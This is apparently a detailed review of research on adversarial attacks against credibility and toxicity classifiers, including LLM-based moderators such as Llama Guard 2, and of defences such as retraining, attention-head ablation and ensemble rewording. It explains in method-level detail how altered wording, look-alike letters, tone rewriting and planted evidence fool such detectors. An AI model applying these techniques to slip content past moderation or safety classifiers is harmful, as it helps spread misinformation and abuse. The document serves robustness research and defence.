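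Przybyła and colleagues attribute the low rumour score mostly to the small share of answers changed, but the component scores suggest that lower semantic similarity mattered just as much. BERT-ATTACK's success rate was about a third lower on rumours than on hyperpartisan news (62% compared with 90%), and so was its similarity score (0.42 compared with 0.63). They warn that the automatic similarity measure may work poorly on tweets, so some of the apparent robustness could be measurement error.

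Rumour classifiers also look much weaker in the targeted test, where an attack must get non-credible text accepted. This table shows the best score against each classifier, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Task | Any change of answer | Non-credible text accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Fact-checking | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Rumours | 0.26 | 0.47 |

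The gap between rumours and the other tasks nearly disappears. Class imbalance may explain this. Only about a third of the rumour and propaganda texts are non-credible, so classifiers trained on them may favour "credible", the answer the attacker wants. Scores rose on those two tasks and fell slightly on the two with balanced classes. The 0.26 greatly understates the risk from someone who wants to spread a rumour.

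### The 80 texts that people checked

Przybyła and colleagues sorted the 80 high-scoring alterations from their manual check by type of change:

| Type of change | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Typing or punctuation | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Grammar | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Change in minor sentences only | 13 | – | – | 2 |
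| Large change of meaning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The 82.5% that kept enough of their meaning includes every row except the last. If all 15 changes to minor sentences counted as failures, that share would fall to 64%.

The successful changes also suggest that the classifiers relied on exact wording and punctuation, not only on meaning. In one propaganda test, replacing "homes" with "houses" changed the classifier's answer. In fact-checking, the most common weakness was punctuation, as when a question mark replaced a comma in the evidence.

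All 80 texts came from running BERT-ATTACK against the BiLSTM, the most vulnerable of the four classifiers. BERT-ATTACK changed the BiLSTM's answer on about 1,400 texts, so the researchers checked roughly the top 6%.

### The 2024 contest and its two rankings

InCrediblAE, the CheckThat! contest for attack programs, invited teams to improve on these results. Six teams attacked three classifiers on the four BODEGA datasets and a set of COVID-19 tweets. The classifiers were a BiLSTM, BERT, and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. The organisers had trained the RoBERTa model on altered texts and kept it secret until a week before the deadline. The official ranking averaged the BODEGA scores over the 15 combinations of dataset and classifier.

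OpenFact, the team of Lewoniewski and colleagues, won with an average of 0.75 by combining attacks. For example, when its modified BERT-ATTACK failed on a text, the team used a genetic algorithm. TextTrojaners came second with 0.71, using a beam search that could remove words as well as replace them. BERT-ATTACK on its own would have scored 0.43. SINAI, which replaced letters with look-alikes, came last with 0.35.

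The organisers, Przybyła and colleagues, used fact-checking attacks on the RoBERTa classifier for the human evaluation. The table compares the human judgements with the automatic results for the same task and classifier, and also gives the confirmed rate.

| Team, in official order | BODEGA score | Answers changed | Kept meaning | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
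| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The human judgements almost reverse the official ranking. MMU_NLP and TurQUaz did about equally well by confirmed rate, which also takes failed attacks into account. MMU_NLP replaced characters and words, while TurQUaz used look-alike letters and split words with spaces. TextTrojaners had the best BODEGA score on this combination but the worst confirmed rate. Its program chose words that fit the context without checking whether they resembled the words they replaced.

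These results apply only to fact-checking. Many of the same word changes might have left a partisan article just as partisan. The judgements are also somewhat uncertain, since the first two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.52 before a third settled their disagreements.

The annotators saw both versions of each text with the differences highlighted, so SINAI's 99% shows that people could still understand the altered texts. It does not show that they would have overlooked the look-alike letters, although Przybyła and colleagues conclude that such letters can deceive a reader's eye. A platform can also undo much of this substitution by converting unusual characters back to plain letters, as Rusert and colleagues did for offensive-language classifiers.

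### Fifty queries instead of thousands

Several of the contest's programs needed more queries than any platform is likely to allow. TextTrojaners used an average of 15,458 queries per rumour thread against the RoBERTa classifier. An attacker who made each query by posting, at 100 posts a day, would need about five months to alter one thread.

TREPAT, which uses language models to paraphrase text, works within 50 queries per text. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion first compared six open language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. None was clearly best, so they chose OLMo 7B for its transparency. Prompts to make news and encyclopaedic text less formal, and tweets more formal, worked best.

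They tested TREPAT with its usual small changes and in a simpler form that submits whole paraphrases. They also made a version of BERT-ATTACK that chooses words at random instead of ranking them first, so it can start replacing words immediately. BeamAttack is the TextTrojaners program with reduced settings. The table shows BODEGA scores at 50 queries, averaged over the same four types of classifier as before.

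| Program | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Hyperpartisan news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| BERT-ATTACK without ranking | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| BeamAttack | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| TREPAT, whole paraphrases | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| TREPAT, small changes | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The query limit protects long texts most. On hyperpartisan news, BERT-ATTACK changed 90% of the answers without a limit, while TREPAT's whole paraphrases changed 30% within 50 queries. Short texts remain vulnerable, as the small changes succeeded on 45% of propaganda sentences and 42% of fact-checking texts. Whole paraphrases succeeded on 70% of the propaganda sentences, but they differed so much from the originals that they had the lowest score on that task.

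TREPAT's lead depends on attackers having few attempts, because BeamAttack's wider search becomes an advantage at 250 queries. Some attackers can also use early queries to reduce the number they need for later texts. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion describe XARELLO, their earlier program, which trains against one classifier to learn which changes work and then needs far fewer queries per text. If the platform often updates the classifier, that training may be wasted.

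As with propaganda, the two linguists preferred TREPAT's version for meaning, choosing it in 66% of fact-checking cases, 69% of rumours and 75% of news articles. The last two figures come from only 41 threads and 44 articles. The results for naturalness were closer, and on fact-checking the linguists preferred the rival program in 60% of cases, partly because TREPAT tended to produce repetitive text. In one claim, it described an American film as an "american 1986 american movie".

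Language models also tend to soften crude or sensitive wording, and the researchers found that many such paraphrases were too different from the originals to be useful. A model with fewer safeguards might produce stronger attacks.

#### A doubt about similarity scores for long texts

Some of the differences between programs may come from the scoring. Against the BiLSTM, the BERT-ATTACK version without ranking and TREPAT's small changes both kept the character similarity of news articles at about 0.995, but semantic similarity was 0.66 for BERT-ATTACK and 0.94 for TREPAT. A 0.5% difference in an average article is a few words, which could hardly damage enough sentences to lower the average to 0.66. The programs may format text differently in a way that affects the score, although Przybyła and colleagues designed the scoring to ignore spacing and capital letters.

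TREPAT would still lead on news if both programs had the same semantic score, but by a smaller margin. Doubt about the semantic score also affects the contest results. On hyperpartisan news, OpenFact raised the BODEGA score against BERT from BERT-ATTACK's 0.60 to 0.91. BERT-ATTACK had already changed 96% of BERT's answers, and most of OpenFact's gain came from a rise in semantic similarity from 0.64 to 0.92.

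### Rewriting the style or tone

The programs so far mostly change the wording of a text. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on content, which include changes of style and tone, from attacks on the social context around a post and on the evidence used to check it. Le and colleagues (2020) showed that an attack on social context, adding a comment below a text, could change a credibility classifier's answer.

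Wu and colleagues trained SheepDog, a RoBERTa classifier, on both original and restyled articles so that it would rely more on content and less on publishers' styles. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested it on 90 political news articles from the PolitiFact dataset and on four restyled versions of them. A language model had rewritten real news in the style of the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*, and fake news in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*. SheepDog's macro-F1 fell from 90% on the originals to between 80% and 82% on the restyled versions.

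It is unclear how much of this loss came from fake articles being classified as real. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe each version as restyling only one class, but each probably restyled both, because SheepDog's recall changed on both classes in all four versions. When the fake articles imitated CNN, for example, its recall on the supposedly unaltered real articles fell from 91% to 80%.

Tahmasebi and colleagues' own attack changes an article's tone by instructing a language model to rewrite it to sound positive, negative or neutral without changing any facts. The attack doesn't use the classifier's outputs, so, like word camouflage, it is fixed, not adaptive. In the main test, the researchers made real news sound negative and fake news sound positive. They used the PolitiFact articles and 1,584 celebrity news articles from GossipCop.

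| Classifier | Macro-F1 on PolitiFact, before and after | Macro-F1 on GossipCop, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81%, 60% | 74%, 58% |
| SheepDog | 90%, 78% | 77%, 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 73%, 68% | 54%, 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 58%, 53% | 47%, 41% |

The prompted language models lost the fewest points, but they started from lower scores. On GossipCop, the fine-tuned RoBERTa still scored higher after the attack than either prompted model did before it.

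Macro-F1 again combines two errors, missing fake news and wrongly flagging real news. Tahmasebi and colleagues also counted how each of Llama's answers changed when they gave every article the same tone, so readers can separate the two errors.

| Tone | PolitiFact: fake caught, of 45 | PolitiFact: real flagged, of 45 | GossipCop: fake caught, of 792 | GossipCop: real flagged, of 792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
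| Original | 22 | 0 | 267 | 159 |
| Positive | 25 | 12 (of 44) | 438 | 401 |
| Negative | 30 | 13 | 505 | 431 |
| Neutral | 16 | 5 | 201 | 162 |

Emotional rewriting made Llama flag more articles as fake, whether they were real or fake, so it caught more fake news than before. Only rewriting in a neutral tone would help someone hide a false story, and it reduced the number of fake articles caught by about a quarter in both datasets. The falls in macro-F1 might make this weakness seem larger than it is.

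Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that current detectors tend to treat neutral articles as real. Their results support this for the two prompted models but not for SheepDog. On neutral versions of the PolitiFact articles, SheepDog caught 98% of the fake ones and wrongly flagged 31% of the real ones. On GossipCop, it wrongly flagged 93% of the real articles. SheepDog may have been reacting to signs of machine rewriting, since a language model had rewritten every neutral article. A control set that a model rewrites without changing the tone would help separate the effect of tone from that of machine rewriting.

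The evidence that the rewrites preserved the facts is also weak. One expert compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals, ten for each tone. The share with unchanged facts ranged from 70% for negative articles, where the model often altered quotations, to 100% for neutral ones. But these samples are small. If a quarter of all neutral rewrites contained a changed fact, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

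### Attacking the evidence

A complete fact-checking system has to find evidence and then compare it with the claim. BODEGA skips the search and gives the classifier the relevant evidence. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) surveys attacks on the whole process, including 38 that alter or invent claims and 13 that alter or invent evidence.

Some attacks disrupt the search for evidence without changing the evidence itself. In 2021, Kim and colleagues used a language model to rephrase FEVER claims in conversational English. For example, "The library was established in 1985" might become "I heard that library's been around since 1985". One Wikipedia search tool's recall, the share of relevant pages it found, fell from 90% to 72.2%. A test that supplies the evidence in advance would not detect this problem.

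Other attacks plant false evidence. Du and colleagues (2022) used Grover, a program that generates disinformation, to write fabricated documents, then added them to the collection that a fact-checking system searches. The system's accuracy fell further as they added more. Claims that the genuine evidence could neither support nor refute were especially vulnerable, perhaps because there was little genuine evidence to counter the fabricated documents. Attackers can also remove evidence. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which classifiers had to recognise when deletions had left the evidence insufficient. Missing adverbial phrases were the hardest to detect.

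Planted evidence needs its own kind of test, with results reported separately from those for reworded claims. If a forged page supports a false claim and the classifier labels the claim "supported", it has compared the two texts correctly. The system's error was accepting the page as evidence. Checking the source might prevent this error, but comparing the claim and evidence more accurately would not.

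These attacks matter more as language models take over the search for evidence. Wei and colleagues list poisoned document collections and instructions hidden in retrieved text among the threats to such systems. They also find relatively few studies of attacks on language models, though the number has recently risen.

### When a changed claim is a new claim

Liu and colleagues require a successful attack on a claim to keep the text fluent and its label consistent. In fact-checking, changing one word can easily break the second condition. For example, evidence that a town library opened in 1985 refutes the claim "The library opened in 1990", but if an attack changes "1990" to "1985", the evidence supports the claim.

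| Altered claim | Correct verdict | Is it a fair test? |
|---|---|---|
| "The library first opened its doors in 1990" | Refuted | Yes, it makes the same claim |
| "The library opened in 1991" | Refuted | Partly, because it is a new claim but still false |
| "The library opened in 1985" | Supported | No, the classifier should change its answer |
| "The library has a café" | Not enough evidence | No, a two-way classifier has no correct answer |

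The second row meets the formal definition of an adversarial example, since a classifier that accepts the claim is wrong. But someone who judges only whether the meaning is the same would reject it. Whether it should count depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants readers to believe that the library is newer than it is could use either year, but one who needs the date to match a forged document would need a specific year.

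Changing the year in a true claim almost always makes it false, but changing the year in a false claim usually leaves it false. A program that alters dates therefore invalidates most of its tests on true claims but relatively few on false ones. The contest's fact-checking set had 200 supported and 205 refuted claims, and its annotators judged meaning without relabelling the texts. OpenFact's 11% may therefore underestimate how many of its altered false claims were still false. Judging verdict and meaning separately, and reporting results for supported and refuted claims separately, would show how many false claims evaded the classifier.

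## Checking whether a larger or retrained model is more robust

A developer whose classifier fails an adversarial test will usually switch to a larger model or retrain the old one. Five steps show whether the change helped. The table uses invented figures for a test with 200 offensive and 200 harmless posts.

| Step | Mistake it catches | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Match performance on unaltered text | A weak classifier looks robust because it has little to lose | Catches 160 of 200 offensive posts | Catches 160 of 200 |
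| 2. Repeat the old attack | The change did not fix the known failures | Catches 48 of 160 altered posts | Catches 136 of 160 |
| 3. Run a fresh attack on the new classifier | The weakness has moved to other words | Catches 48 of 160 | Catches 64 of 160 |
| 4. Try an alteration absent from training | The classifier has learned one disguise | Catches 80 of 160 | Catches 84 of 160 |
| 5. Alter harmless posts too | The classifier flags anything that looks odd | Flags 10 of 200 | Flags 50 of 200 |

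Reporting only step 2 would make a minor improvement look like a solution. In that step, the share of altered posts caught rises from 30% to 85%. But the new classifier catches only 40% under a fresh attack, barely improves on the old one against the unfamiliar disguise, and wrongly flags five times as many harmless posts.

For step 1, the tester can adjust the thresholds until both classifiers flag the same share of unaltered harmless posts, then compare recall. If recall still differs, the number of offensive posts caught after the attack is a safer measure than the attack success rate. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on hate speech, then on political bias and gender bias, and attacked it with A2T, a program that uses the model's weights to choose which words to replace. Between the first and last stages,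 the attack success rate on hate speech fell from 30.6% to 21.6% because accuracy on unaltered text fell from 78.1% to 69.9%, leaving fewer correct answers for the attack to overturn. Accuracy after the attack barely changed, from 54.3% to 55.0%, so BERT had not become better at withstanding it.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) shows why step 3 is needed. The researchers altered texts to fool BERT and RoBERTa, then gave them to Llama Guard 2, a safety model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, only 8 to 15% of the altered texts changed Llama Guard 2's answer from correct to wrong. The same kind of attack succeeded 80% of the time when the researchers aimed it at Llama Guard 2 itself. A developer who had replaced BERT with Llama Guard 2 and tested it only on the texts altered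 to fool BERT would have thought the problem nearly solved.

The new attack should use the same query limit and settings as the old one. Przybyła and colleagues point out that both the model and its training data affect robustness, so a developer who changes both at once cannot tell which one made the difference.

### Are larger models harder to fool?

The abstract of the BODEGA study reports that attacks were up to 27% more successful on Gemma than on BERT. The 27% comes from fact-checking, where the best targeted attack scored 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT, a ratio of about 1.27. These are BODEGA scores, so the figure combines how often the attack succeeded with how little it changed the text. The table shows the best targeted score on each task. A lower score means a more robust classifier.

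| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that classifiers based on newer large models are usually more vulnerable than their predecessors. Gemma 7B did worse than BERT on three of the four tasks, but two of those gaps are only 0.03 and 0.05, on small sets of texts. On the fourth task, hyperpartisan news, the best attack on Gemma 7B scored 46% lower than the best attack on BERT and needed 2,313 queries per article, compared with 754 for BERT. Averaged over the four tasks, Gemma 7B was slightly more robust than BERT.

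BERT and Gemma also differ in more than size. BERT is an encoder, and the researchers fine-tuned it in the ordinary way. Gemma is a decoder, and to save computing power they stored its weights at reduced precision and trained only a small set of added weights, a method called QLoRA. The models' scores on unaltered text differed too. On fact-checking, Gemma 7B had an F1 of 0.97 and BERT 0.94. The researchers write that the Gemma models did better on every task, but BERT was ahead on rumours, by 0.75 to 0.72.

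The paper's table also lists BERT at 340 million parameters, which is the size of BERT-large. The researchers used the base version, which Turbal and colleagues put at 110 million, as do Furniturewala and Zubiaga. The mistake doesn't change the order of the four models by size, but it puts BERT in the wrong place on the paper's graph of vulnerability against size.

Comparing the two Gemma models is fairer because they share a design and a training method. Their scores differ by 0.03 or less on three tasks, which could be due to chance, but the larger model did much better on hyperpartisan news. These results don't suggest that size alone makes a classifier easier to fool.

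Turbal and colleagues tested how transfer learning changes the attack success rate, which is a different question from BODEGA's. They fine-tuned ten models to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias, using 600 examples of the target task. They then repeated this with models that had first trained on 12,000 examples of one of the other tasks. They describe larger models as more resilient, which seems to contradict BODEGA, but they mean that the extra training raised these models' attack success rate less. The rates below are averages over the three tasks and two attack programs, TextFooler and A2T.

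| Model | Parameters | Attack success, target task only | Attack success, related task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2-large | 762 million | 44.2% | 44.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 55.9% | 56.6% |

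Within each family, the attack success rate rose less for the larger model. But the larger models were not consistently harder to attack to begin with, and Gemma 2B had the highest attack success rate of all ten models, with and without the extra training. This fits BODEGA's targeted results, in which Gemma 2B never did better than BERT. A developer choosing between two models needs to compare their attack success rates as well as the rises, because the model with the smaller rise can still be easier to attack.

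For hate speech, the benefit of size is weaker still. The attack success rate was practically identical for BERT, where it rose from 49.0% to 51.5%, and BERT-large, where it rose from 49.1% to 51.6%. The paper's text gives a 20.4% rise for GPT-2 on hate speech, but the table lists that figure under gender bias. The rise on hate speech was 1.9%.

A much larger increase in size may matter more. Jian and colleagues also ran their twelve-round attack on three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Its success rate on abusive posts averaged 95.3% across these models and their fine-tuned versions, compared with 62.5% across the seven leading commercial models. The gap is a reason to test a stronger model, but it does not show how much robustness extra parameters would add, because the commercial models differ from the small ones in training as well as size.

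### Retraining on altered texts

Training a classifier on successful attacks usually helps it withstand similar attacks. The camouflage study found that the benefit shrank when a different program altered the texts, and it may shrink further when the texts come from another dataset. In *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, Omar and Mohaisen (2022) tested this on TweetEval, a collection of tweet datasets. They attacked three classifiers, retrained them on altered tweets from the irony dataset, and then attacked them using hateful and offensive tweets. Each table entry gives accuracy under attack before and after retraining.

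| Classifier | Irony | Hate | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13%, 78% | 13%, 22% | 8%, 17% |
| RoBERTa | 15%, 70% | 12%, 19% | 7%, 13% |
| CNERG, a hate speech model | 11%, 63% | 12%, 17% | 5%, 12% |

The classifiers gained 52 to 66 points on irony but only 6 to 9 on the other two datasets. With 200 altered tweets per test, the margin of error on the smaller gains is about 7 points, so some of them could be due to chance.

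Omar and Mohaisen attribute the poor results to changes in data over time, but their experiment changed the task. Irony is not a kind of offensive language, so a classifier retrained on ironic tweets may have become worse at recognising hate even in unaltered tweets. They do not report accuracy on unaltered hateful and offensive tweets after the retraining, which step 1 would require. The gap may also come partly from mixing steps 2 and 3. The researchers split their altered irony tweets into training and test halves, so the high irony scores seem to come from tweets altered before the retraining. For the other two datasets, they describe attacking the retrained classifiers. A fairer test would be to retrain a classifier on last year's hateful tweets and then run a new attack on this year's.

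Turbal and colleagues tried adversarial training on tasks that were closer to one another. They repeated BERT's three stages of training with altered texts making up 10% of the data. After the last stage, A2T succeeded on 26.4% of the gender-bias texts, down from 33.1% without the altered texts. On hate speech, the first dataset in the sequence, it succeeded on 25.3%, up from 21.6%. These figures contradict the paper's claim that adversarial training helped most on the first dataset. Accuracy after the attack was also lower with adversarial training on hate speech (52.5%, compared with 55.0% without it), but not on the other two datasets.

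#### Retraining on ordinary posts

Jian and colleagues fine-tuned their three small models on 5,000 posts from a real moderation platform, half of them harmful, and repeated the twelve-round attack. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR@Readable) before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | All posts | Abusive posts | Pornographic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2%, 89.1% | 98.3%, 94.4% | 98.6%, 79.0% |
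| Qwen3-8B | 91.2%, 91.4% | 93.2%, 92.5% | 98.6%, 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6%, 92.5% | 96.8%, 97.0% | 97.7%, 96.4% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved overall, mostly because it caught more pornography. When Jian and colleagues repeated the attack three times on a subset of the posts, the standard deviation for each original model was between 0.5 and 0.8 points. Repeating the attack would be unlikely to erase Qwen3-4B's 3.1-point gain, but Qwen3-8B's 0.2-point change is too small to distinguish from that variation. They fine-tuned each model only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

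The paper concludes that training on static moderation data does little against an attacker who keeps adapting. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't extend to adversarial training, because the training posts were ordinary moderation samples, not the attack's own rewrites. The fine-tuning also taught the models to answer only yes or no, whereas the test requires a reason and a verdict under a detailed policy, and this mismatch may have hidden some of the benefit. The benchmark has no harmless posts, so it cannot show whether Qwen3-4B became better at recognising harm or just more likely to block any post.

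#### Training the attacker as well

One way to defend against an adaptive attacker is to train the detector against one. RADAR, a 2026 system for detecting fake news, trains an attacker and a detector in rounds. This makes step 3 part of training, where a single batch of altered texts would quickly go out of date. The training attacker cannot serve as the final test, because the detector has learned to resist it in particular. An independent test needs an attack program that was not used in training and has its own way of choosing and replacing words.

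### Switching off an attention head

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to repair classifiers without retraining them. Each layer of a Transformer such as BERT has several attention heads, each of which computes its own weighted mixture of the token vectors. The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa have 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. The researchers altered texts until the classifier got them wrong, then set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured whether the classifier's answers improved.

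They did this for BERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on ToxiGen and on human-written comments from Jigsaw. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, switching off a single head raised accuracy on the altered texts by 70.4 percentage points, from almost zero. The gain was 50.5 points for BERT on Jigsaw and about 24 for both models on ToxiGen. Heads chosen using half of the altered texts worked equally well on the other half, to within one point.

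#### What the 70 points consist of

The abstract puts the cost at no more than 0.6 points of accuracy on unaltered text. That figure depends on a test set in which only 7.9% of comments are toxic. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off two heads in the RoBERTa model and varied the share of toxic comments, the cost was 1.67 points with 10% toxic comments and 36.88 points with 90%. These two results are enough to estimate what happened to each kind of comment:

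cost = t × L − (1 − t) × G

Here t is the toxic share, L is the percentage-point fall in toxic comments caught, and G is the percentage-point rise in harmless comments correctly let through. Solving the equation for the two results gives L as about 41 and G as about 3. The paper reports the gains on altered texts in the same form, so the same method works for them. The table shows the estimates for all four classifiers with two heads switched off. These estimates reproduce the paper's results for the other mixtures to within one point.

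| Classifier | Unaltered toxic texts caught | Unaltered harmless texts flagged | Altered toxic texts corrected | Altered harmless texts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 21 points fewer | 1 point fewer | 0% | 74% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 41 points fewer | 3 points fewer | 0% | 97% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 2 points fewer | 1 point fewer | 13% | 34% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 1 point more | 3 points more | 40% | 26% |

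On Jigsaw, the repair apparently recovered none of the disguised toxic comments. The attack had also caused the classifier to flag harmless comments, and correcting those errors accounted for nearly all the recovered accuracy. This fits Furniturewala and Zubiaga's description of the heads as selective detectors of the toxic class, since switching off such detectors makes a classifier flag fewer comments of every kind. RoBERTa's accuracy on the balanced and natural test sets implies that it caught about 63% of unaltered toxic comments before the repair, so it would catch only about 21% afterwards, leaving a platform that wanted to stop disguised abuse worse off.

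The ToxiGen results are less impressive in total but more useful. RoBERTa corrected an estimated 40% of the altered toxic statements and lost almost nothing on unaltered ones. But the researchers measured every gain on texts made to fool the unrepaired classifier, which is step 2. An attacker could run the same program on the repaired classifier to find words that mislead the remaining heads, and the paper reports no such attack.

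For Llama Guard 2, switching off one attention head raised accuracy on altered ToxiGen texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. The abstract gives the same 0.6-point limit for the drop in accuracy on unaltered text, but the paper's limitations section states that the researchers have not yet measured that drop for Llama Guard 2.

#### Compared with retraining

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared switching off two heads with two kinds of retraining. Adversarial training by the fast gradient method changes the token vectors during training in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Their data augmentation added one altered text to the training data for every three originals. Each entry gives accuracy on unaltered and then on altered text.

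| Repair | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9%, 0.0% | 94.5%, 0.0% | 82.3%, 0.2% | 86.2%, 0.0% |
| Two heads off | 94.7%, 66.0% | 93.9%, 73.1% | 81.4%, 29.1% | 85.5%, 29.8% |
| Fast gradient method | 95.0%, 42.7% | 94.9%, 69.0% | 83.2%, 35.0% | 86.9%, 38.7% |
| Data augmentation | 88.7%, 65.8% | 83.6%, 59.1% | 82.9%, 45.3% | 86.5%, 58.9% |

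On ToxiGen, data augmentation is clearly the best of the three, with the largest gains on altered text and no loss on unaltered text. The Jigsaw columns are hard to interpret, because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 92.1% on the unaltered comments and get every altered harmless comment right. RoBERTa's 83.6% after augmentation suggests that it flags too many harmless comments. It misclassified 16.4% of the comments, and only 7.9% are toxic, so at least 8.5% of all comments must be harmless ones that it flagged.

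The fast gradient results on Jigsaw also come from the best point in unstable training runs. BERT's accuracy on altered texts fell from 42.7% after the third pass through the training data to 10.9% after the fourth. RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% after the first pass to 12.4% after the second. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed for either model, so a developer who tracked only that would not have noticed the drop.

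#### Differences between demographic groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also measured the effect of switching off two heads separately for each group mentioned in the texts. For BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy on altered texts rose by 49.7 points for comments mentioning Black people, 57.5 for White people and 90.0 for Hindus. On ToxiGen, the gains ranged from 9.8 points for Chinese people to 43.2 for Native Americans. Some of the Jigsaw groups, including Hindus, have fewer than 30 altered comments, and the researchers advise caution about those results. The ToxiGen figures come from about 700 texts per model across 13 groups, or about 50 per group, so their margin of error is roughly 12 points.

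These differences measure how well the repair worked for each group. The paper presents them as unequal vulnerability to attack, but nearly every text in the comparison had already fooled the classifier. Measuring vulnerability would require the attack success rate for each group. The mix of labels could also explain part of the differences. If the repair on Jigsaw corrects only harmless comments, a group whose comments are more often toxic will show a smaller gain, even if the classifier treats every group alike. Reporting toxic and harmless texts separately for each group would show how much the mix of labels matters. It would also show for which groups the classifier misses abuse and for which it removes harmless posts.

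### Defending against several kinds of attack

Most repairs target one kind of alteration. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a detector hardened against one kind may score 90% against some attacks and 10% against others. They designed a detector, ARHOCD, to handle changes to characters, words and whole sentences, and tested it on hate speech, rumours and extremist content.

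ARHOCD relies on attackers having to keep the meaning of the text. When a post arrives, a language model writes several new versions with the same meaning. Several detectors then score the post and all its versions, and the system combines the scores. Suppose a detector gives "That doctor is a turn1p" a 0.30 probability of being offensive but gives four rewordings 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.60. The average is 0.66, so the system flags the post even though the detector gave the original wording a low score. The full design uses a weighted average, which gives less weight to detectors whose scores vary widely between versions of the same post and to versions on which the detectors disagree.

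Training alternates between the detectors and the component that sets the weights, using a separate set of altered texts for each. If both learned from the same texts, the weights would reflect how well the detectors had memorised those texts rather than how robust they are. Chai and colleagues report that ARHOCD improved accuracy under attack on all three kinds of content and handled a broad range of attacks.

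The method assumes that the new versions keep the post's meaning and that the detectors usually classify them correctly. The meaning can change because language models tend to soften crude wording, as tests of TREPAT showed. If the model rewrites an insult as mild criticism, the new versions will shift the average towards "not offensive". The detectors can fail when the hostility is only implied, since a detector that misses the implication in one wording will probably miss it in the others. Hyperpartisan news is also a problem because a neutral rewording removes the style that the classifier relies on.

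A new attack on such a system has to target the whole system, including the language model that does the rewording. An attack on a single detector would only confirm that the rewording removes disguises made for that detector. The tester also needs to account for the computation, since running three detectors on each post and its five rewordings takes 18 classifications and a call to a language model. A platform could limit this by rewording only the posts that score close to the threshold, but a post whose disguise moved its score far below the threshold would then escape the extra check.
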